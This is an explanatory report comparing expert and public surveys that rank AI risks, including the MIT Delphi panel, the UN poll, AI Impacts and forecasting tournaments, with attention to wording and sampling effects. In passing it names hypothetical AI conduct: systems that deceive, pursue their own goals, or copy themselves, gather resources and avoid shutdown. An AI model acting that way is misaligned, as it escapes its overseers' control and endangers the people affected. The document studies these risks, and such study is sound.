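They did this for two possible futures. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

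Between rounds, members saw charts of the panel's answers, other members' anonymous comments, and an AI-drafted summary of those comments. Later forms came filled in with each member's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. The paper does not report how much the ratings changed between rounds, so it is hard to tell how much repeating the survey affected the results.

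### Which risks came out as most severe

These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe if governments and companies take practical measures.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
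| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive, hack or help design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own behaviour. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong in both categories. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" means that whoever owns the most powerful AI gains wealth and control at everyone else's expense. "False information" covers only errors that AI spreads unintentionally, because deliberate disinformation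 has its own entry.

All five scores lie within 0.05 points of each other, so their order means very little. The intervals show how much each percentage might have changed with a different set of similar experts. The true probability may lie outside them, since a panel can agree closely and still be wrong.

Saeri's team warns against combining the 18 risks that reached 10% into an overall probability of catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. But catastrophes are likely to be linked, and because the categories overlap, a single cyberattack could count under several of them.

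### How two identical scores can hide different dangers

To get a severity score, the team multiplied each level's number by the share of points it received and added up the results. Suppose two experts divide their points like this:

| Level | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | 0 | 15 |
| 2 Minor | 10 | 10 |
| 3 Substantial | 40 | 20 |
| 4 Severe | 40 | 20 |
| 5 Catastrophic | 10 | 35 |

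A's score is (10 × 2 + 40 × 3 + 40 × 4 + 10 × 5) ÷ 100 = 3.5. B's is (15 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 20 × 3 + 20 × 4 + 35 × 5) ÷ 100, which is also 3.5. Yet A gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, and B gives it 35%.

The two answers get the same score because the scoring treats every step on the scale as equal, even though the number of deaths rises by very different amounts from one step to the next. If a substantial harm kills 50 people, a severe one 100,000 and a catastrophic one a million, A's answer implies about 140,000 expected deaths and B's about 370,000.

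Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tie at 3.49 in the panel's results, but the chance of catastrophe is 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. The experts who rated competitive dynamics must have placed the rest of their points higher up the scale, which suggests they were surer of serious harm but less worried about catastrophe. The two intervals overlap, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, a government that mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes should sort the list by the chance of catastrophe, which would move competitive dynamics from joint first to fourth among these five.

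Averaging across people also hides differences. If nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and a tenth puts it at 65%, the average is 11%, which is above the 10% mark even though nine of the ten put the chance well below it. Rowe and Wright suggest using the median, or leaving out extreme answers, when a few people could distort the mean. Saeri's team reported means, and it found that experts disagreed most about these worst cases. It described 10% as a reference point for comparing risks, and accepted that small changes to the wording of the scale could move some risks above or below it.

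### What counted as a catastrophe

On this scale, either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion is enough for level 5, "catastrophic". Treating the two as equal would value a life at $100,000, a small fraction of what US regulators normally use. Panel members didn't have to endorse that valuation, but one who expected huge fraud losses and one who expected an engineered pandemic would both have put their points on level 5.

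Some members thought AI would easily reach the financial threshold of $100 billion over five years, or $20 billion a year. One wrote that AI-assisted scams already cost more than that. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the result would count as catastrophic even in a society that was flourishing overall. Probably the most important caveat to the headline figure is that the survey did not separate the points by type of harm, so the shares representing deaths and financial losses are unknown.

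The team answered that a single scale for 24 risks has to mix different harms, and that only a separate Delphi study could show which harms are equivalent. It also conceded that a permanent worldwide dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. It had first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after testing the survey on six experts. That left a gap, and one panel member asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. The team decided that a sixth level would make the survey more tiring without making the answers much more precise.

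Members also had to choose what to compare a harm with. One described a formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, which makes those patients less likely to get a transplant. Whether the formula does harm depends on the alternative, which might be a better test that their insurance wouldn't cover.

Risks are also hard to rank when they do harm mainly by making other risks worse. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, an article from MIT's business school, Slattery called competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". One panel member revised their scores for it, reasoning that severe disasters can begin with companies cutting corners in a race. Another member, by contrast, rated the lack of transparency in AI systems low because its consequences already appear elsewhere on the list. Both approaches are defensible,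 but when raters differ on whether to count a risk's effects on other risks, the ranking partly reflects that choice.

AI welfare, the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, fitted the scale worst because none of the ten kinds of harm included harm to an AI system. The team told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Some considered harm to AI, and others harm to people who wrongly believe that AI can suffer. One expert thought the risk was almost certainly not real, but that if it was, the suffering could be far greater than in all factory farming to date. The team left AI welfare out of its main charts and asked readers not to take its low ratings to mean it is unimportant. But the summary includes it in the claim that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of catastrophe.

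### Who the experts were, and what each of them rated

Saeri's team acknowledged that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may well worry more about the subject than their colleagues do. Four out of five of the people the team invited did not complete the survey, and their views are unknown.

Asking people to rate only their own field may have raised the figures further, because people who spend their careers on a danger probably take it more seriously than most. The panel members also judged their own areas of expertise. Rowe and Wright report that a couple of studies found self-rated expertise to be a useful guide, but several others found no relationship between it and real expertise.

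A less obvious problem is that each risk was in effect rated by a different group of experts, although many people belonged to several groups. If environmental specialists are generally more pessimistic than privacy specialists, environmental harm will rank higher, even if nobody who knows both subjects would rank it that way.

The team replied that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. It accepted the drawback that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

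The panel was also less international than "37 countries" suggests. Of the 211 members who gave their region, 79% were in North America or Europe, 17 people were in Asia, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. This matters for risks that may affect other regions most. One member argued that the global south is especially exposed if AI resources stay concentrated in the north. The team said it had tried to recruit a diverse group and suggested that future studies could adjust the weight of different groups' answers, though with only two African members, this would mostly amplify two people's opinions.

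### Why the experts' top concerns gave a different order

The team also showed all 24 risks to the whole panel and asked members to choose up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of members, ahead of power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality were each chosen by 21.6%. The top risk's share was only about twice the roughly 12.5% that each risk would have received if the choices had been spread evenly.

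Competitive dynamics and false information are missing from this top five, and overreliance on AI rose from 20th by severity to eighth. One likely reason is that different people answered each question. Specialists had scored the severity of overreliance, but anyone could pick it as a concern, including people who had just read about it in the news. Saeri's team suggested this, and also that members cared about things the severity scale didn't capture. The scale has columns for deaths, property and privacy, but none for emotional dependence on a chatbot or the gradual loss of people's own judgement.

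The question was also different. One member who chose overreliance said they had left out likely risks that governance or better engineering would probably soon address, and had looked for risks that are hard to prevent or reverse. The severity question did not call for this kind of judgement about priority.

The ranking also depends on how the list divides up the risks. If the repository had merged disinformation with the closely related loss of a shared reality, between 22% and 44% of the panel would have chosen the merged entry, depending on how many people picked both, and it could easily have come first.

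### Who would suffer, and who should act

The panel rated seven groups, from AI developers to the general public, on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. Vulnerability meant how exposed a group is and how badly the harm would affect it. Responsibility combined a group's duty to act, its ability to act, and its part in causing the harm.

The panel rated AI users and the people affected by AI's decisions as the most vulnerable, typically at 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. It gave the most responsibility to companies that develop general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, again with ratings of 4 or 5. It rated companies that provide computing power and data among the least vulnerable and gave them comparatively little responsibility. Of 14 economic sectors, the panel considered information (which includes broadcasting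 and telecommunications), finance and national security the most vulnerable.

For these ratings, though not for severity, the team defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median and more than 60% falling exactly on it. If 40 people rated a group and the median was 4, at least 36 had to answer 3, 4 or 5, including at least 25 who answered 4. The paper's supplement gives the second threshold as more than 50%, which would reduce the 25 to 21.

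Members reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" (5), but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable" (3). Saeri's team concluded that experts agree most about the extremes. The difference may partly reflect how medians work, since a median of 5 means that at least half the answers are 5, while a median of 3 is possible even if few people answered 3.

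Panel members disagreed a lot about responsibility in their comments. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife. If the law blames manufacturers for stabbings, he or she argued, they will make blunt knives. Another thought that calling regulators responsible for fraud was like calling judges responsible for crime. A third, commenting on lost jobs, argued that mine owners, unions and governments should look after unemployed coal miners, and that the makers of solar cells owe the miners nothing. The team recognised that more data would not settle these arguments, because they are mostly about values. A government should therefore treat this part of the results as informed opinion about who ought to act.

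The project's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, stating that the experts "point to three implications": stronger controls, enforceable rules in place of voluntary action by companies, and international coordination with structural reform. The researchers drew these conclusions; the survey did not ask the panel to choose between policies. The proposals do fit the ratings, and some panel members argued for them in their comments.

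### What mitigation would change

Practical safeguards reduced the expected severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The chance of catastrophe fell most for risks where it had been high. It dropped by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, by nine for weapons and cyberattacks, and by eight (to 9%) for AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

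Five risks stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while power centralisation and the combined entry for inequality and unemployment were at 11%. Environmental harm was not among the five most severe risks under business as usual, and it had the fewest raters. One member argued that technical fixes alone would not change much about power centralisation, because the companies building AI are also the best placed to profit from it.

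According to Saeri's team, many risk management frameworks, including the guidelines US agencies use for dams, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But engineers can draw on a long record of how dams behave, whereas the panel's percentages are beliefs, as the team stressed. Slattery was more cautious in Burnham's article, describing the risks as ones that experts think deserve attention now, without predicting that they will happen.

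A larger drop after mitigation doesn't necessarily mean that a risk is easier to reduce. The team gave three possible explanations for the larger drops: experts may consider those risks more manageable, work on them may already be under way, or a high number may simply have more room to fall. The survey can't show which of these apply. One member also wondered whether people were just subtracting a round figure such as five or ten points.

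Panel members also had different measures in mind. For competitive dynamics, one member imagined AI developers setting up a joint insurance company and policing each other through it. For dangerous capabilities, another imagined controls on computing power and compulsory tests before release. The team had deliberately kept the description short because it feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would steer people's answers without meaning much to them.

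Saeri's team did not ask participants which measures work, what they cost or what side effects they have. The team listed this among the study's limits and proposed another Delphi study to compare possible measures. Without that comparison, the results cannot provide the ranking of actions that Hammitt recommended. The team added that if nobody knows how to reduce a catastrophic risk, the answer might be to restrict the technology itself.

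## How much do expert rankings depend on who is asked, how and when?

The MIT and Queensland ranking reflects one panel's answers to one set of questions in late 2025. Other expert surveys have produced different rankings and very different probabilities. Some of this variation comes from which experts were asked, but the wording and timing of the questions can matter just as much.

### What 348 experts told the United Nations

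In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI, with members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. At its request, the office of the UN's technology envoy polled 348 experts from 68 countries between 13 and 25 May 2024. The body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), presents the results of this poll, called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check.

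The office first invited its own contacts and the advisory body's, including guests at the body's expert discussions. During the poll, it used regional networks and referrals from respondents to invite more people, especially from regions often left out of debates about AI. Of the respondents, 175 were citizens of Western countries, a UN group that covers western Europe, the US, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. The other 173 included 67 Africans, whereas the MIT panel had only two members in Africa. The split was a little less even by residence, with 57% of respondents living in Western countries. The sample was not random, and people in the UN's networks may care more than most AI specialists about war and inequality. The office did not report how many people ignored the invitation.

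Respondents rated 14 areas from 1 ("not concerned") to 5 ("very concerned"). The question was how worried they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. These are the top five areas and three from the bottom of the list, with average ratings for each group:

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Western | Other regions | Men | Women |
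|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information and impersonation | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 | 4.43 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 | 4.05 | 4.20 |
| Concentration of wealth and power | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 | 3.95 | 4.28 |
| Malicious use by criminals and terrorists | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 | 4.01 | 4.06 |
| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 | 3.61 | 4.21 |
| Lost jobs | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 | 3.37 | 3.53 |
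| Unintended autonomous action by AI | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 | 3.01 | 3.26 |
| Unintended interaction between AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 | 2.88 | 3.16 |

The top-ranked risk depends on who is asked. False information ranks first among Western experts and women, while armed conflict ranks first among men and experts from other regions. Some of the differences in score are tiny, with three risks within 0.04 points of each other among men.

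Differences by gender and region are harder to dismiss. Women were more concerned than men about all 14 areas, with the largest gap on human rights violations (4.12 against 3.49). Women ranked discrimination third, while men ranked it sixth. The 30 Latin American and Caribbean experts rated lost jobs at 3.96, compared with a Western average of 3.36, but a few answers could change the average for such a small group.

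Technical knowledge made less difference than gender. Experts who train or develop AI rated their overall concern at 3.95 on average, and the rest rated theirs at 4.00. Among those without that background, women averaged 4.17 and men 3.82. Inviting mostly men could therefore skew a panel's result more than inviting too many engineers or too many lawyers. The poll cannot show whether women expected more harm than men or gave the same harm more weight.

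### Why the UN and MIT lists differ

Two of the risks the MIT panel rated most severe, dangerous capabilities and a race between developers, had no separate entries on the UN list. "Unintended autonomous action" came second from last in the UN poll. Its closest match on the MIT list is AI systems that pursue their own goals, which the MIT panel gave about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes.

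The regional make-up of the two panels does not explain this. Western experts in the UN poll were less worried about autonomous action than the others, so a panel drawn mostly from North America and Europe should have ranked it even lower. Who volunteers may matter more, since people who sign up for a long study of AI risk have probably thought more about loss of control than people in the UN's networks.

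The wording explains more. An expert could believe that AI systems acting on their own might kill a million people by 2030 and still not expect much harm from them within 18 months. That person would answer "slightly concerned" to the UN and put a good share of points on "catastrophic" for MIT, without contradicting themselves. The UN also asked whether harms would grow, so a serious harm expected to stay as bad as it is now should get a low rating.

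The MIT team also asked its whole panel to pick top concerns, a question much closer to the UN's. The top three answers, led by weapons and cyberattacks, would have fit near the top of the UN list. The two surveys were also about 16 months apart, and in that time AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, went from demonstrations to everyday products. Because the sample, wording, time horizon and date all differed, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the difference between the rankings.

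### The advisory body's objection to ranking

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI called a complete and permanent list of AI risks a fool's errand, and argued that managing risk has to go beyond "listing or prioritizing". It wanted governments to ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable for the harm. Two officials can agree that false information is the top risk and still disagree about whether to protect voters, children or people falsely accused in a fake video, and each choice leads to a different policy.

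The poll included an open question about who would be harmed. Of the 188 experts who gave a usable answer, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities. Children, women and people whose jobs are easy to automate also came up often. The MIT panel, which chose from seven fixed groups defined mostly by their role in AI, named users and people affected by AI's decisions.

This is a good argument for adding a second question, but the first is still needed. A government that cannot protect every vulnerable group at once still has to rank them. That ranking also depends on who is on the panel. Half the respondents came from outside the West, and fewer might have named the global South if more of the panel had been Western.

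### How a few words change the probability of extinction

The best evidence on question wording comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 survey. The team invited everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

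That rate is normal for a survey of this size, but people who were especially worried or dismissive may have answered more often than their colleagues. To limit this, the organisers described the survey only vaguely in the invitation. They also checked whether respondents were unusual, and found no differences that would change the results much.

The organisers randomly assigned some respondents to one of three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", meaning a lasting loss of human control over the future.

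| What might cause it | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Humans' inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row describes one way the event in the first row could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to picture. The third row should be lower than the first because it sets a deadline, but the two medians are the same.

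Medians exaggerate the effect here. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5% to 10%, while the two means differ by only about three percentage points. This also complicates comparisons over time. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median for the first question doubled from 5% to 10% while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A small shift in answers around the midpoint can double the median. Slightly under half of those asked the first question in 2023 answered 10% or more, compared with 51% across all three versions in 2024.

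Journalists mostly reported the 2023 result as a belief among researchers that AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounted. That summary drops the part about disempowerment. It also hides the spread. The researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, puts it at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

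Other changes of wording had larger effects. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Answers also depended on whether respondents chose years to match given probabilities or gave probabilities for set years. The first method put a 50% chance of the "task" milestone 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated AI's threat to humanity. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events gave far lower estimates, and answers to the different versions differed by a factor of almost a million.

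A change of audience can have a similar effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that attendees who were asked nearly the same question as in the AI Impacts survey gave a median answer of about 50% before the event began. People who go to a talk on the dangers of AI are hardly typical, and the question had an added condition, multiple-choice answers and a later date. But a reader who saw only the headline figures, 5% for AI Impacts and 50% for the Harvard event, might think that one group had made a mistake.

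AI Impacts also asked 1,345 researchers at AI conferences how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. False information was also the top risk for experts in the UN's networks, who were asked about "concern" over 18 months. Grace and colleagues point out that the word "concern" is ambiguous, since people may choose a scenario because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both.

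More than half of the researchers considered it at least a very important problem to get AI to do what people want, not merely what they literally ask for. But on the whole, they did not think this problem was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

### When experts argued with superforecasters

One possible remedy for disagreement is to bring in skilled forecasters, let both sides argue, and pay for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The plan, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, was that teams would compete for cash prizes, and the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill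 would bring them to a shared answer.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts and superforecasters did not reach a consensus on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Counting all causes, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

Limiting the discussion to AI did little to bring forecasters closer together, so having too many subjects to cover may not explain why the earlier participants disagreed. In 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI alone, in which 22 people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

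The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change somebody's mind. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point. The groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a large fall in population or wellbeing. The sceptics put the chance of such harms at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed and whether society would have time to adapt.

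When argument doesn't settle a disagreement, a government still has to decide whom to believe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study concerned mainly with biological catastrophes, favored the superforecasters. Participants who gave lower estimates of catastrophe had been better at predicting what other people would forecast, those who gave high estimates showed signs of being too pessimistic in general, and the limited evidence on track records also supported the superforecasters. Better evidence on track records is now available for AI.

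### How the forecasts have scored

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Testing this takes dozens of forecasts with known results.

Someone who always states the long-run average can be well calibrated but useless, so researchers often also use the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and one of 30% scores 0.49.

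When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups' forecasts about AI were too cautious, the superforecasters' more so.

| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
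|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups forecast the Olympiad result poorly, with Brier scores of about 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, though the experts gave it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the four results about the same technology are not independent tests, because anyone who misjudged the general pace of progress would get them all wrong. Both groups also made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting cheap hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster than they did.

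Two simple methods, assuming that nothing changes and extending the current trend, did better than the typical individual. The group's median was much more accurate than its members, but it still did not beat extending the trend. This is a reason to trust a panel's combined answer more than any one expert's, and to ask whether the panel improves on extending the trend.

The institute's most important finding for rankings is that people who did well on the 38 short-run questions were no more or less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than people who did badly. A good record of predicting next year's AI scores therefore doesn't qualify anyone, on either side, to settle the argument about extinction.

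Superforecasters also did poorly in a later comparison. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd had also underestimated progress. These scores cover only predictions about what AI can do, which are easier to check than predictions about how much harm it will cause. Experts who correctly expected better models could still be wrong about how people would use them.

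AI systems can now be asked for forecasts too. One won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026, and an analysis by the institute that July suggested the best systems had caught up with superforecasters on its question set, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. These systems will be cheap to consult often, but their long-run forecasts, like those of people, can't be scored yet.

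### How fast a ranking ages

Since mid-2025 the institute has put new questions every month to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, made up of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, in the first results, about half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

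Wording caused problems here too. *Introducing LEAP* gave the average expert's chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025), a critic's post, quoted the actual question, which asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. That differs from the probability of rapid progress. If every expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", the average answer is 23%, even though nobody expects most of the panel to choose it. The critic also objected that even the slowest of the three scenarios assumed very capable AI, which left sceptics with no suitable answer.

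A standing panel is valuable mainly because the same people can answer the same question again. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, members of one such panel rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Credit cards are an example of a 7, electricity of an 8 and agriculture of a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their answers by a point or less.

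AI advanced faster than experts in the same survey expected. The median expert forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system managed tasks of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new model.

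Forecasts about mathematics have also shifted. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave even odds that by around 2050 AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. In 2025, the median member of the standing panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the prize problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. The two groups differed, and the second question also counted help, so the passage of time may explain only part of the shift.

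In the UN's May 2024 list, men and women both ranked unintended autonomous action near the bottom, as did Western and other experts, so inviting a different mix of experts would probably not have raised it far. The passage of time did more to raise concern. In October 2026 OpenAI said that it would no longer train its most advanced models on the live internet, citing significant risks, according to news reports collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the 2026 panel of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a group of experts that reports every five years, concluded that some risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging.

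None of this proves that the UN's experts misjudged the question. Their answers covered an 18-month period that ended in November 2025, and one in six of those who were very worried about unintended harms had mentioned agents as a likely surprise. But it would be a mistake to treat their list as current in late 2026. One company's precaution doesn't show that autonomous action now does more harm than fake videos, but it is a reason to ask experts again.

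Slow publication makes rankings more out of date. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 came out 21 months later, in September 2026. But some risks keep their rank longer than others. False information ranked first in the AI Impacts survey of 2023 and the UN poll of 2024, and unintentional false information was still among the five most severe risks on the MIT list in 2025.

### What a ranking can support before anyone can score it

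For the gravest risks, waiting for the outcome won't settle who was right. Nobody would be left to compare the forecasts after an extinction, and survival would barely distinguish between them. The superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 implies a 99% chance of survival, and the experts' 6% implies 94%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.05 (99/94), which is almost no evidence.

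The MIT panel's forecasts will be easier to check because they end in 2030. The panel gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the expected number that do is at least 1.8 (18 × 0.10), whether or not the risks are linked. If none does, the panel probably overestimated the risks. However, links between the risks would make it more likely that none causes a catastrophe by chance, and new safeguards would change what the outcome shows about the forecasts.

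A government can often act without knowing which group of experts is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, that one group puts its chance at 20% and another at 1%, and that a safeguard would cut the chance by a tenth. The safeguard is worth $200 billion to the first group and $10 billion to the second. If it costs $5 billion, both should support it. If it costs $50 billion, the decision depends on which group the government believes, and the government should say so instead of obscuring the choice by averaging the estimates.

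The same test applies to the order of a list. A risk that stays near the top when the panel, the question and the year change, as false information does, has a strong claim to attention. If a risk's rank changes with the wording, as it does for loss of control, officials need to find out what each group was assuming before they move any money. A low rank in an 18-month forecast can be out of date before the budget it influenced has been spent, so the list needs a date for asking the question again.

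## Which AI risks do people put first in polls and online voting?

In most recent polls, people worry most about lost jobs and false information. But when 1,000 Americans chose between pairs of statements in a 2023 online vote, they ranked the group of statements that included lost jobs ninth out of 15, and put rules and oversight above every specific danger. Part of the difference probably comes from how people were asked.

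### What a poll measures when people know little

In spring 2025 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed adults in 25 countries. A median of 34% had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing, according to The Living Library's *How People Around the World View AI*. Few of them had probably compared risks such as biased algorithms and AI-designed weapons before being polled. People who haven't tend to improvise an answer from a news story or a worry about their own job. Their answers are good evidence of what alarms them, but weaker evidence of what they would want a government to do first if they had time to think.

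Some pollsters let people say they have no view. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that a third of Americans chose "not sure" when asked whether AI would benefit or harm them personally. Without that option, they would have had to pick a side or skip the question. Many people also choose a middle option. In the 25-country survey, a median of 42% were equally concerned and excited about AI, while 34% were mainly concerned.

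A fixed list of answers can hide what people care about. *Wiki Surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2015) describes an experiment on what people value in a job. Virtually everyone who saw a list of five answers picked one of them, but nearly 60% of those who saw no list gave an answer that wasn't among the five.

When Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, showed Americans a list of 20 possible harms from AI, they worried most about lost jobs. In its open-ended interviews with about 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, the most common worry was that AI is unreliable (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic study reveals what users expect from AI and what worries them*. Using a list may explain only part of the difference, because people who use Claude see its mistakes. But in Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), inaccurate information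 was also among the main reasons Americans gave, in their own words, for calling AI unsafe.

The order of the answers also matters. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin showed in 1987 that when people picked desirable qualities for a child from a printed list, they chose a quality more often if it appeared near the top. Pollsters deal with this by shuffling the list. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) showed each person five of 13 AI problems, chosen and ordered at random.

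That survey also shows why ratings are a poor way to rank problems. Americans didn't have to prioritize one problem over another, and on average they rated all 13 between "somewhat important" and "very important".

People can agree with a single statement about one risk without weighing it against others. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. Yet an AI that goes rogue and destroys civilisation came last on Anthropic's list of 20 harms. People can hold both views without contradiction, but a campaigner who quotes only the 70% leaves out how the danger ranks against other harms.

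### What recent polls put first

YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, using Anthropic's list. Anthropic (2026) reported that 64% worried about job loss, 56% about people losing the ability to think for themselves (cognitive dependency), and 52% about misinformation. Only 27% worried about rogue AI, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Job loss was the most common worry in every state and among both Democrats and Republicans.

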